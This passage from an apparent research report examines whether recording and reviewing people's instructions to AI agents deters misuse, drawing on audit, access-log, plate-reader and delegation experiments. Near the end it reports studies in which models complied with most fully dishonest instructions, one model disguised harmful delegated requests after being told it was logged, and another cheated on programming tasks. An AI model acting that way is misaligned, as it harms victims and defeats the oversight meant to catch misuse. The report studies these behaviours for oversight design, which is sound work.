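A past audit also raised a municipality's chance of later legal action (a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor) by 20%. The increase was concentrated in municipalities that had their own judicial district. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave to estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, with elections playing a smaller part. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, while the 8% and the 20% rest much more directly on the lottery. The researchers also tested whether mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better and found no support for this.

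Brazilian auditors also had stronger evidence to pass on than Indonesian auditors did. Nearly three-quarters of the irregularities found in Brazil involved corruption rather than poor administration.

Avis and colleagues describe another Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, in which federal auditors told 120 municipalities that they would visit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. This raised the chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, raising the chance of an audit by 96 points reduced missing money by about 30%. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but together they hint that the first increases in review have the largest effect. A company that finds human review expensive might get much of the benefit of checking every agent record by raising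 the share it checks from 1% to 20%.

### Warnings to computer intruders

Mayors are publicly known, draw salaries and answer to voters. Computer intruders are more like anonymous criminals, because the computer's owner usually doesn't know who they are and they can easily move to another machine.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into. Some displayed a warning once an intruder was inside, and others did not. The researchers observed 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the second.

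The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this pattern restrictive deterrence, in which offenders limit an offence to reduce their risk instead of giving it up. The warning did less to shorten repeated intrusions on computers with more bandwidth, which are presumably more useful to an attacker. The deterrence model predicts this, because a larger gain can outweigh the same threat.

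A shorter intrusion helps the victim only if the intruder does less damage. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) examined what intruders did once inside. The warning had no significant effect on whether they looked around the system or changed who could use its files, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. It might still have had a modest effect. Some intruders probably used automated scripts, which don't react to warnings, so the results would understate any effect on people who read them.

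A notice that the provider keeps records may affect anonymous users of an AI agent in much the same way. It might lead some to finish quickly or split a job between sessions, but it is unlikely to keep them away.

### Whether feeling watched is enough

If the feeling of being watched were enough to restrain people, a notice would not need a credible threat behind it. Psychologists have tested this with pictures of eyes, which may make people feel watched even though nobody is looking.

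Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled experiments in 2017 on whether images of eyes affect generosity. According to the British Psychological Society, their two analyses found no evidence that the images changed how much people gave (26 experiments with 2,700 people) or whether they gave anything at all (27 experiments with nearly 20,000 people). In a companion paper on moral judgement, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) concluded that such cues have inconsistent effects or possibly none.

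However, giving more to a stranger is quite different from refraining from harm. Dear, Dutton and Fox pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* and estimated that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. Antisocial behaviour is closer to misuse than generosity is, and their estimate is the best evidence that a reminder could work without a threat. But the experiments averaged only about 136 people each, and small experiments that find nothing often go unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller.

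Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects that the generosity analysis left out field studies such as his own. He accepts that the effect has proved fragile in laboratory games with money, but thinks it might still be real in some everyday settings. He argues that only replications in those settings would settle the matter, and that more laboratory games would add little.

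Given this evidence, a reminder above the box where people type instructions to an agent is worth trying because it takes little effort to add. But a company shouldn't rely on it, because employees may get used to it and the conspicuous stickers on police cameras in Miami Beach had no large benefit.

### Lawful reading after the Snowden disclosures

Surveillance can discourage lawful behaviour too. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of online surveillance by America's National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects. He used 48 articles related to terrorism, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016).

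A simple comparison of average readership before and after June could mislead, because readership may already have been rising or falling. Penney therefore used interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it. In its basic form, the number of views in month t is

a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T),

where T is the month of the event, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is b, the change in trend is d, and c is the sudden jump or drop. If the first line predicted 3 million views for June and the second line started at 2 million, the drop would be a third.

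Penney found an immediate drop in traffic of over 30%, according to *Recent research* (2017), The Signpost's newsletter about studies of Wikipedia. He ran the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic to check that the drop was not part of a general decline. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell more for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive for privacy. This supports his explanation, since a general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously be greater for privacy-sensitive topics.

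The method can't rule out the effects of other events around the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. A surge just before the break would tilt the first line upwards and make the drop in June look larger than it was.

The Signpost notes that Wikimedia's combined figures for mobile and desktop go back only to 2015. Earlier counts could therefore miss people who had switched to reading on their phones. But that switch was gradual and affected every subject, so it doesn't easily explain a sudden drop in one group of articles.

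It is also unclear how long such an effect lasts. An earlier study of Google searches found a similar dip after the leaks, but searches returned to normal within a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*.

Many of Wikipedia's readers apparently stayed away even though they had done nothing wrong and faced hardly any risk of punishment. The computer intruders kept coming after an explicit warning. This loose comparison suggests that a vague threat of surveillance may deter cautious, law-abiding people more than determined offenders.

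A company could check for this when it starts recording what employees ask their agents. It would need anonymous counts of lawful but sensitive requests, such as questions about illness or trade unions, from before and after it announced the recording, along with counts of routine requests for comparison. Starting the recording in different offices at different times would make an unrelated event, like the Boston bombing, less likely to distort the result.

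## Access logs in hospitals and police databases

A nurse opening a patient's chart or a police officer looking up a car is acting much like a person directing an AI agent. Both have permission to use a powerful system, and they type a short command to get private information about somebody who doesn't know about the request. The system keeps an access log of who made each request, when, and which file or number plate it concerned. Unlike the owner of a computer that strangers break into, the employer knows whose login was used and can dismiss that person.

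Hospitals and police forces have kept access logs for years, so these logs are the closest working precedent for agent records. The match is imperfect because one instruction to an agent can produce a thousand searches, rather than the single search a database command usually produces. A database log also leaves out the purpose of a search unless the user types it in.

Misuse has continued in both hospitals and police databases. The head of the American health department's civil rights office called staff snooping in patient records "a recurring issue", according to The Hospitalist. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* (2026) cites an Associated Press investigation from a decade earlier that found hundreds of cases of officers looking up romantic partners, neighbours, journalists and others in confidential databases.

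### An email on the night of the breach

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), the most informative study of access logs, followed 444 staff at a large academic medical centre who had, without permission, opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre's monitoring software flagged them between January and July 2018, and later checks confirmed that all the accesses were breaches.

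On the night of the breach, 219 of the staff received an email stating that the centre had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat breaches | 4 | 326 |
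| Repeat breaches involving the same patient as the first | 4 | 313 |

The email made staff 95% less likely to repeat the offence. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 98% for this reduction, so chance can't explain the result.

The same log recorded both groups, and the same software flagged them. The centre disciplined no one until the trial ended, when it took action against everyone. The only planned difference was that one group learned straight away that their employer had noticed. Two in five people in the other group broke the rules again, as the deterrence model predicts when a violation brings no response.

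The email may have made some recipients fear for their jobs or feel ashamed, and it may have taught others a rule they hadn't known. The centre barred staff from opening the records of relatives and friends without prior written authorisation, and someone checking a parent's test results might have thought it harmless. Nearly all the repeat breaches involved the same patient as before, which is as consistent with worry about a parent as with jealousy over a former spouse. Sending a third group a general reminder of the rule, without mentioning their own conduct, would have helped to separate ignorance from fear of being caught.

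The study measured only repeat offences by people who had already opened a record they shouldn't have, so it can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues the log had deterred from trying at all. Many offenders may also need only one look. In the group that heard nothing, 60% didn't offend again during the study, although those flagged in July had little time to. The telephone company employee who wants his former partner's address needs to look it up only once, so an email that night would come too late to protect her.

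Some of the emailed staff may have asked a colleague to look up records for them, or used a colleague's login, and the study would have missed this. The study also lasted only seven months, which may be too short to show whether any effect fades. When hospitals tracked hand-washing with badges, the improvement continued for 20 months before it began to fade.

It is unclear whether the trial was randomised. The article's subtitle calls it "nonrandomized", but its methods section says that the 219 staff were "randomly selected", and the registry entry, which Veeva reproduces, calls it "a randomized trial". If managers chose whom to warn, they might have picked people less likely to reoffend. The article doesn't compare the two groups' jobs or earlier conduct, which would have helped settle the question. The registry entry describes the trial in the past tense, so it isn't evidence that the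 researchers fixed their analysis in advance.

The methods section also has a sentence comparing the Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which apparently belongs to another paper. This doesn't affect the counts, but it suggests that nobody checked the text carefully, and "nonrandomized" may be another mistake. In any case, managers would have had to predict employees' behavior very accurately for selection alone to explain the gap between 2% and 40%.

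One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The registry lists Protenus as the trial's lead sponsor, according to MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, and the company promotes the 95% figure on its website. A hospital with no stake in the product should repeat the trial. It could leave half of its offenders unwarned for a few weeks rather than seven months and still detect an effect of this size, since 88 of the 326 repeat breaches came within ten days of the first offence.

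Other hospital evidence is weaker. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 employees of a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy rules, but stated intentions are a poor guide to whether people will look up a neighbour's records out of curiosity.

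### Searches that police logged and nobody stopped

California police use a network called CLETS to search driver, vehicle and criminal records. Police agencies must tell the state justice department about any investigation of misuse, which few other systems require. In a 2025 post, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that 761 investigations between 2019 and 2023 found at least 7,635 violations.

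Of those violations, 6,789 (89%) came from a single investigation at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Staff had used the network for background checks on applicants for concealed-gun permits, which the rules specifically forbid. This sounds more like a bad office routine than snooping, and the department retrained everyone. The other 846 violations included hundreds at two more agencies in 2023 and some by officers pursuing personal vendettas.

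Serious punishment is far from certain even after an investigation has begun. Over the five years, agencies reported 42 firings, 50 resignations and 55 suspensions for misuse of the network, or about one such outcome for every five investigations. Courts convicted seven people. One officer lost his job after prosecutors accused him of using the network to set up a traffic stop for his fiancée's former husband. A jury acquitted him, and he now works for another police department 30 miles away.

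After Senior Sergeant Lyn Fleming of the New Zealand police died on duty on New Year's Day 2025, staff with no part in the case opened files about her death in the national police database. The force audited accesses from the first two weeks of January. By late February, it had judged just over a third of them legitimate and about a quarter probably unauthorised, and had yet to decide on the rest, according to RNZ's *Audit finds police officers illegitimately accessing sensitive case files* (2025). *Waikato police officer makes 1700 off-duty database queries* (Williams, 2025) gives the final number of staff who had looked without good reason as 50.

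The force said it already actively audited and monitored the database. Curiosity about a colleague's death is also a much weaker motive than jealousy, so it should have been fairly easy to deter. Either these staff thought they were unlikely to get into trouble, or they didn't think they were doing anything wrong. The president of the police union said some of them didn't understand the policy as well as they should.

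The log worked well as evidence once the force checked it. Few people had any reason to open those files, so any unfamiliar name stood out. By February, everyone whose check wasn't work-related had admitted it, and some received written warnings. Improper searches about ordinary members of the public are harder to recognise. Williams describes a Waikato officer who made about 1,700 queries off duty over 19 months, mistakenly believing this would make them a "good cop".

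### How the Milwaukee searches came to light

From 26 March to 26 May 2025, a Milwaukee officer used Flock's licence-plate system to follow a woman he was dating and her former partner. He searched for one plate 55 times and the other 124 times, according to CBS 58's *MPD officer criminally charged, accused of using license plate recognition system*. Department policy required a reason for every search, and he typed "investigation" all 179 times.

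The officer searched for one plate twice a day on average, so anyone who sorted the log by officer and plate would probably have noticed. The department says it learned of the allegation only in December. One of the two had looked up their own plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released by public bodies, and then complained. Detectives audited the officer's searches only after that complaint.

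Prosecutors charged him in February 2026. He resigned, pleaded guilty to attempted misconduct in public office and received a year's probation and a $500 fine, according to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026). The department has since made every user reapply for access.

The website can find such cases partly because Flock records each search, along with the officer's stated reason, in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. About 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. A public-records request in one town can therefore uncover searches by officers in another state, even if those officers' department keeps its own log private.

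The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, keeps a list of officers accused of using licence plate readers to follow people they were romantically interested in. Only a few of the dozens of cases it analysed began with an internal investigation. Most began when a victim went to the police, and several began when reporters noticed odd patterns in public logs. Internal audits can also catch misuse. In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit found that an officer had searched for his former girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. Maurer (2026) reports in *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* that officers in the Georgia county face dismissal and criminal charges after an internal investigation.

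A log does little to help a victim who can't read it. The Georgia woman whose former boyfriend was a police chief asked for a restraining order, but a judge refused because she couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing. The Washington Post reports that she couldn't get the records that would have shown his searches as they happened. She learned how many searches he had made from a website called Have I Been Flocked. Publishing logs can also help criminals, who can use the same website to find out whether the police are looking for their cars.

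Some officers seem to have judged the risk of review correctly. A Florida officer fired over 192 improper searches told The Washington Post that nearly everyone in his department misused the system and that the department didn't audit it enough. His chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules. Others carried on when they knew they were under suspicion. For weeks following a prosecutor's complaint against him, an Idaho sheriff kept looking up his wife's car, several times a day.

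### Whether stated reasons are worth recording

The ACLU argues that logs are a weak safeguard when they rely on officers to explain their own searches. It cites an EFF analysis of 11.4 million Flock searches over six months, in which more than 14% (about 1.6 million) gave only "investigation" as the reason. Some officers typed "LMAO" or "idk", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). Milwaukee police entered "investigation" more than 1,000 times in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* (2026), so the stalking officer's entries did not stand out.

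The ACLU also expects stated reasons to become less informative. A Texas officer recorded that a search was for a woman who had had an abortion, and the public learned of the search from that entry. Other officers will have noticed the scandal that followed. In text messages that reporters obtained, a member of a police task force complained that a man called Hutch had taken away their access to Flock. The explanation given was that someone using Hutch's account might have entered "immigration" as a reason and drawn attention. Cases like these show officers that an honest entry can cause trouble, which gives them good reason to write vaguely.

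Flock responded by letting departments require a case number for each search, and in August 2026 it announced that case numbers would be mandatory, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Flock Announces New Safety Features After Police Misuse* (2026). The ACLU objects that officers can invent case numbers, and that outsiders can't tell from a number what the case is about. Both points are true, but a case number is still an improvement over a stated reason like "investigation", which is almost impossible to disprove, because an auditor with access to the case file can check whether the car has anything to do with the case.

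Stated reasons may also help to reveal misuse that officers don't see as wrong, because people who think a search is part of their job have little reason to disguise it. CalMatters' *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* reports that police in Southern California broke state law more than 100 times in one month by searching plate readers on behalf of federal immigration agencies. An anti-surveillance group discovered this from a database of the police queries.

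In *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026), Flock Safety replies to its critics that every search is tied to a user, that officers can't erase the log, and that logs have often helped to identify and prosecute people who misused the system. The Milwaukee case supports this. The victims would have had only a suspicion without the log, which gave prosecutors 179 dated searches, and the officer pleaded guilty. The main weakness of these logs is shared logins. According to the Institute for Justice, prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer with using a colleague's credentials to track his former wife more than 1,000 times.

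But Flock's defence mostly concerns proof, which people usually need only after someone becomes suspicious. The company also argues that bad officers would behave just as badly without the technology and would be less likely to get caught. Some probably would, but without plate readers, an officer who wanted to check a car's location twice a day would have to follow it or hide a tracker on it, which takes more effort and carries more risk.

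The ACLU objects to relying on the one field that the officer fills in, not to logging itself. The system itself records the login, the plate and the time of each search, and automated review can use those instead. Flock's audit tool, introduced in April 2026, looks for repeated searches for the same vehicle and for searches by off-duty officers. It was optional for departments until August, when Flock announced that misuse detection would be mandatory for every customer.

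Agent records contain the same two kinds of information. The instruction is partly a self-reported reason, which the principal can word to sound innocent, but the list of files the agent opened is much harder to disguise.

### Why counts of detected cases can't measure deterrence

Flock says reported misuse is rare relative to its more than 140,000 monthly active users. The Institute for Justice had listed about 90 cases by November 2026, a few of them on other systems. The list doesn't establish whether misuse itself is rare, because it omits any officers who weren't caught. It would be just as long if 1,400 officers, or 1% of Flock's users, had misused plate readers in this way and about 6% of them had been caught.

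The list had only 14 cases in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Many of the cases added since then involve searches made before April, so closer checking accounts for much of the growth. Reporters were reading logs, victims had a website to check, and departments had new audit software.

California's figures are just as hard to interpret. In 2017, the state recorded 143 abuses of a network that police used more than 2.8 million times a day, according to EFF (2018). That is about one abuse for every seven million uses, which is too low to believe. EFF also noted that two of the state's largest forces, the Los Angeles police and the county sheriff's department, had failed to file their yearly reports. Recorded violations averaged about 90 a year from 2019 to 2022, then jumped to 7,275 in 2023, mostly because of one investigation into gun permits. EFF warns that the raw records also contain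 errors and duplicates.

As with complaints against the police, the number of detected cases can change because a force detects a different share of the misuse. Suppose officers in one force make 200 improper searches a year and the force detects 5% of them, or 10. It then buys software that detects 25%, and its officers, knowing this, cut their improper searches to 120. The force now detects 30, three times as many as before, although misuse has fallen by 40%. If it stopped checking, it would detect none, even if misuse continued.

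The hospital trial avoids this difficulty because the same software monitored both groups throughout. Unless the emailed staff became better at hiding misuse, the difference between 4 and 90 reflects a difference in what people did.

A police force could get closer to that by checking a random sample of searches in the same way every few months, before and after it announces more review. Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the department, plans to audit a random sample. The sample would have to be large, because if one search in 10,000 is improper, a sample of 1,000 would contain no improper searches about nine times out of ten. Choosing officers at random and examining all of their searches would probably work better, because a few people often account for many of the improper ones.

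## Laboratory experiments on people who delegate to AI

Someone who directs an AI agent can have it open a neighbour's medical chart, which a snooping nurse would have to do herself. Being able to delegate the act seems to change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of them on people who could earn more if a machine lied for them.

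The main experiments used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned a bonus of 35 cents. A participant who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents. The stakes were tiny, but earlier research found that people who cheat in this task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport.

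In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the die rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some of those assigned a machine wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6". Others chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest reporter, an occasional cheat or someone who always reported six. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

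| How people reported the rolls | Honest, when they had to delegate (95% interval) | Honest, when they chose to delegate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves, without a machine | 95% (90 to 98) | 95% (93 to 99) |
| By writing rules | About 75% (67 to 81) | About 75% (67 to 84) |
| By choosing training data | About 50% (43 to 60) | About 50% (37 to 58) |
| By setting a goal on the dial | 12% (8 to 19) | 16% (10 to 25) |

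The figures for the dial probably exaggerate how many people meant to cheat. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the setting at the honest end of the dial, and moving it one notch would have earned them only about 4 cents extra. If everyone had picked one of the seven settings at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

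But people did not pick at random. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what chance would produce. The pattern across the four groups also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

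The researchers stored every roll, instruction and report, and participants who saw the dice on the researchers' own web page could easily have guessed this. Cheating rose steeply even though the record was complete in every group. But nobody faced a penalty, so the experiments can't show how a record would affect cheating if it could lead to one.

### Moral distance

Köbis and colleagues think that delegation makes cheating feel less wrong. That would lower M, the moral term in the inequality G > p × S + M. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

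The results suggest that this distance has two parts. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, but the machine made the false report, and honesty fell from 95% to 75%, a drop the researchers had not expected. Honesty fell much further among people who used the dial. They could ask for profit and leave the machine to work out that this required false reports, so they could benefit from a lie without ordering it.

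Moral distance is still an interpretation, because the researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards and found no clear pattern in the answers. Participants may also have reasonably assumed that a setting on the dial was acceptable to use because the researchers offered it.

In another of the experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a chatbot and for a human. This experiment is a better guide to how often people would ask an agent for something dishonest, because people direct most of today's agents in writing. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, which is close to the figure for people who wrote rules and far below the figure for people who used the dial.

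### What a vague instruction leaves in the record

Scientific American quotes one participant's instruction, which included the line "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A reader can guess what the participant wanted, but the participant could deny having meant it.

Köbis and colleagues also had other people read the instructions and judge how dishonest they were, much as a reviewer of agent records would. These readers classed 40% of the instructions as requests for cheating, compared with 25% according to the writers and 26% according to GPT-4. Most of the gap between readers and writers came from requests for partial cheating. Readers and writers therefore disagreed about what at least 15 in every 100 instructions meant. Some writers may have understated their intentions, and some readers may have been too suspicious.

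A log of a vague instruction may therefore not clearly show intent. If the telephone company employee tells his agent to "help me send a present" to his former partner, the agent may look up her address and display it. The log would show the lookup under his login, but he could say that he never asked to see the address. If this excuse halves the chance that the company punishes him, it also halves his expected loss, from £11,250 to £5,625 when the company reviews every record.

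A person may not need to hint at all, because they can choose an agent known to be dishonest and give it a proper instruction. When Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past reports, the principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for principals to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. An agent could state what it is about to do and wait for the principal to confirm. The employee would then have to approve "display the customer's home address", which would leave better evidence of his intent and might also make him reconsider. Recording the messages around an instruction can also help establish intent.

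### Human subordinates refuse more often

Köbis and colleagues compared machines with human subordinates by giving the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest instructions and the people carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross, so underreporting took money from a charity. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the fully dishonest instructions, and humans carried out 26%.

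The tax result needs careful interpretation because an agent can fail to carry out an instruction in full without refusing it. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report all the outcomes for cases where principals wanted to declare no income.

| Agent | Declared all income | Declared some income | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

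In the tax game, human subordinates and GPT-4 were equally likely to declare the full income. When they didn't, many humans compromised by hiding only part of it, which GPT-4 hardly ever did.

These figures are for old models. The main comparisons used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and further tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Without extra safeguards, all of them carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions in both games. Newer models may refuse more or less often, so the findings about people's requests are likely to stay accurate for longer than those about how models respond.

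People gave humans and machines similar instructions. In the die-roll task, the instructions did not differ significantly. In the tax game, principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant gap. The researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited for that experiment because their instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. These exclusions make such a small gap less certain.

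An employee who uses an agent no longer runs the risk that a colleague will refuse to help. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to humans, which could partly make up for losing that check. But a log doesn't prevent the harm the way a colleague's refusal does.

### Observers who could flag an instruction

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody reads the instructions people give their agents. In the experiment, 600 principals told a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy in a die-roll task, where dishonest reports could cost a charity money. Principals made more unethical requests of AI agents than of human ones, and the charity lost more money when the agent was an AI.

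The researchers then showed instructions to 300 observers, who could pay some of their own money to flag one. Flagging cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity. Observers flagged more often when the instruction was more unethical, and whether it went to a human or an AI made no difference in itself. Because the instructions sent to AI were more unethical, observers flagged them more often, which fully offset the added harm.

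To do this, the flagging rate had to rise with the seriousness of the request. If observers had flagged half of all instructions regardless of seriousness, they would have halved the harm from both kinds of delegation, and AI delegation would still have been worse by the same proportion.

An invented example shows how this can work. A mild instruction costs the charity £1, and observers flag one in five mild instructions. A serious instruction costs it £3, and observers flag four in five. All agents do as they are told, and flagging an instruction cancels the loss.

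| 100 principals who instruct | Mild instructions | Serious instructions | Loss without flagging | Loss with flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | £80 | £46 |
| AI agents | 20 | 50 | £170 | £46 |

Without flagging, AI delegation does more than twice as much harm. With flagging, the losses are equal, but the charity still loses £46 in each case.

This is correction after the fact and provides no evidence of deterrence. Principals gave their instructions in a separate experiment and never faced the observers, so the flags could not have influenced them. Principals who expected observers might have asked for less. They might also have worded their requests more carefully, making the requests harder for observers to judge.

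The experiment also made review unusually easy. Observers looked at instructions that stated how far to favour profit, whereas a reviewer at a company has to find one bad request among thousands of ordinary ones and then interpret it. The harm in the experiment was financial, so flagging could undo it, but nobody can reverse an address lookup.

The finding that observers treated human and AI delegation alike fits an earlier experiment on advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let participants pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly. Participants punished less if the person had been advised to be selfish, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. So an employee who blames the AI agent may get some sympathy, but probably no more than one who blames a colleague.

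### Telling people that software will check their work

A small experiment in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a notice changes how people use AI. Tabach asked 21 people to write two short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a yellow banner saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their work and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine saw no banner.

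Most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median overlap was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others. Warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece on average, and a few stopped using the chatbot, but the groups were so small that either difference could be due to chance.

Tabach then asked 251 judges to compare pairs of pieces and pick the one that a human had written. Over 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach calculates that chance would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in a thousand times. But the calculation treats every comparison as independent, when all of them involved the same 41 pieces by the same 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and removing that person's work cuts the warned writers' share to 52%,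 which would probably not be significant even by Tabach's method.

The assignment also wasn't random, although the paper's summary describes it as random. Participants with odd numbers went into one group and those with even numbers into the other, which is probably harmless.

The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. It was also a weak test of deterrence, because using the chatbot broke no rule and a high score had no consequences. Tabach cites two studies of plagiarism software at universities. In one, medical students also faced penalties, and plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive year groups. In the other, which tested a warning about the software at the University of Botswana, plagiarism fell only from 20.5% to 16.2%. The deterrence model predicts this contrast, but the two universities also differed in many other ways.

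Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, did attach a penalty to false reports. Participants saw a random draw in private and reported the result, knowing that they might be checked and that a false report could cost them a substantial sum. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine did the checking and whether participants knew how the checking worked.

When the rules were clear, people cheated by about the same amount whether the auditor was a person or a machine. When the rules were unclear, they cheated by a larger amount if the auditor was a machine. Fewer people cheated a little, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum. This suggests that a company using software to review agent records should explain how the review works. But employees could use the explanation to avoid detection, and an experiment with only one report per person couldn't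 reveal that. The experiment also didn't involve delegating to an AI, and because everyone in it faced a possible check, it doesn't measure how much checking deters people compared with no checking.

### AI models in the role of principal

An AI model can also be a principal, when it splits a task and hands the parts to other models. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful tasks and told some of them that the system would log their subordinates' actions and hold them responsible. One model became far less likely to pass on a harmful request. Another kept delegating but worded its requests to look more acceptable, and its subordinates completed more of the harmful tasks.

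The results from the two models don't carry over to people. A person who reads a warning about logs thinks about losing a job or a reputation, and has some experience of how often such threats are carried out. For a model, which has no job to lose, the warning is more text in its instructions, and it may work by signalling that the developer wants the model to be careful. Consistent with this, Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that a notice of recording reduced one model's cheating on programming tasks, but that a plain rule against the cheat, with no mention of a record, reduced it at least as much.

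### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether people believe their instructions to an AI are recorded or reviewed. Researchers have, however, begun to vary what AI agents are told about being recorded. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), for example, some agents are told that a human auditor reviews their team chat.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to build from existing ones. Participants would instruct an agent to report die rolls, and any money gained through false reports would come out of a donation to charity, so that cheating has a victim. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups.

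| Group | What participants learn before they instruct the agent |
|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing beyond the usual consent form |
| Record only | The system stores their instructions under their participant number, but nobody will review them during the study |
| Some review | A person will review 10% of the records and fine anyone who meant to cheat $1 |
| Frequent review | A person will review 50% of the records, with the same fine |

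With the original dice, the most anyone can gain by cheating is 25 cents. If the reviewer recognises every case, the expected fine is 10 cents in the third group and 50 cents in the fourth. Deterrence should therefore have no effect in the second group and a much larger effect in the fourth than in the third. Self-awareness should have most of its effect in the second group. The record-only group might cheat more than the group with no notice, as monitored people did in the experiment by Thiel and colleagues.

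Half of each group would write their instructions and half would use the goal dial. The reviewers would be real people who could fine a participant only if convinced that the participant had meant to cheat. If vague instructions protect people from punishment, review should restrain dial users less than writers. The researchers would judge success by how much money the charity lost, because a count of openly dishonest instructions would fall even if people merely learned to hint.

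To measure displacement, the researchers could let some participants in the recorded groups pay 5 cents to use a second agent that keeps no individual record. For this agent, they could store only the total it paid out across all its users. Running the task weekly for a few months would show whether the deterrent effect fades as people discover how rare fines are.

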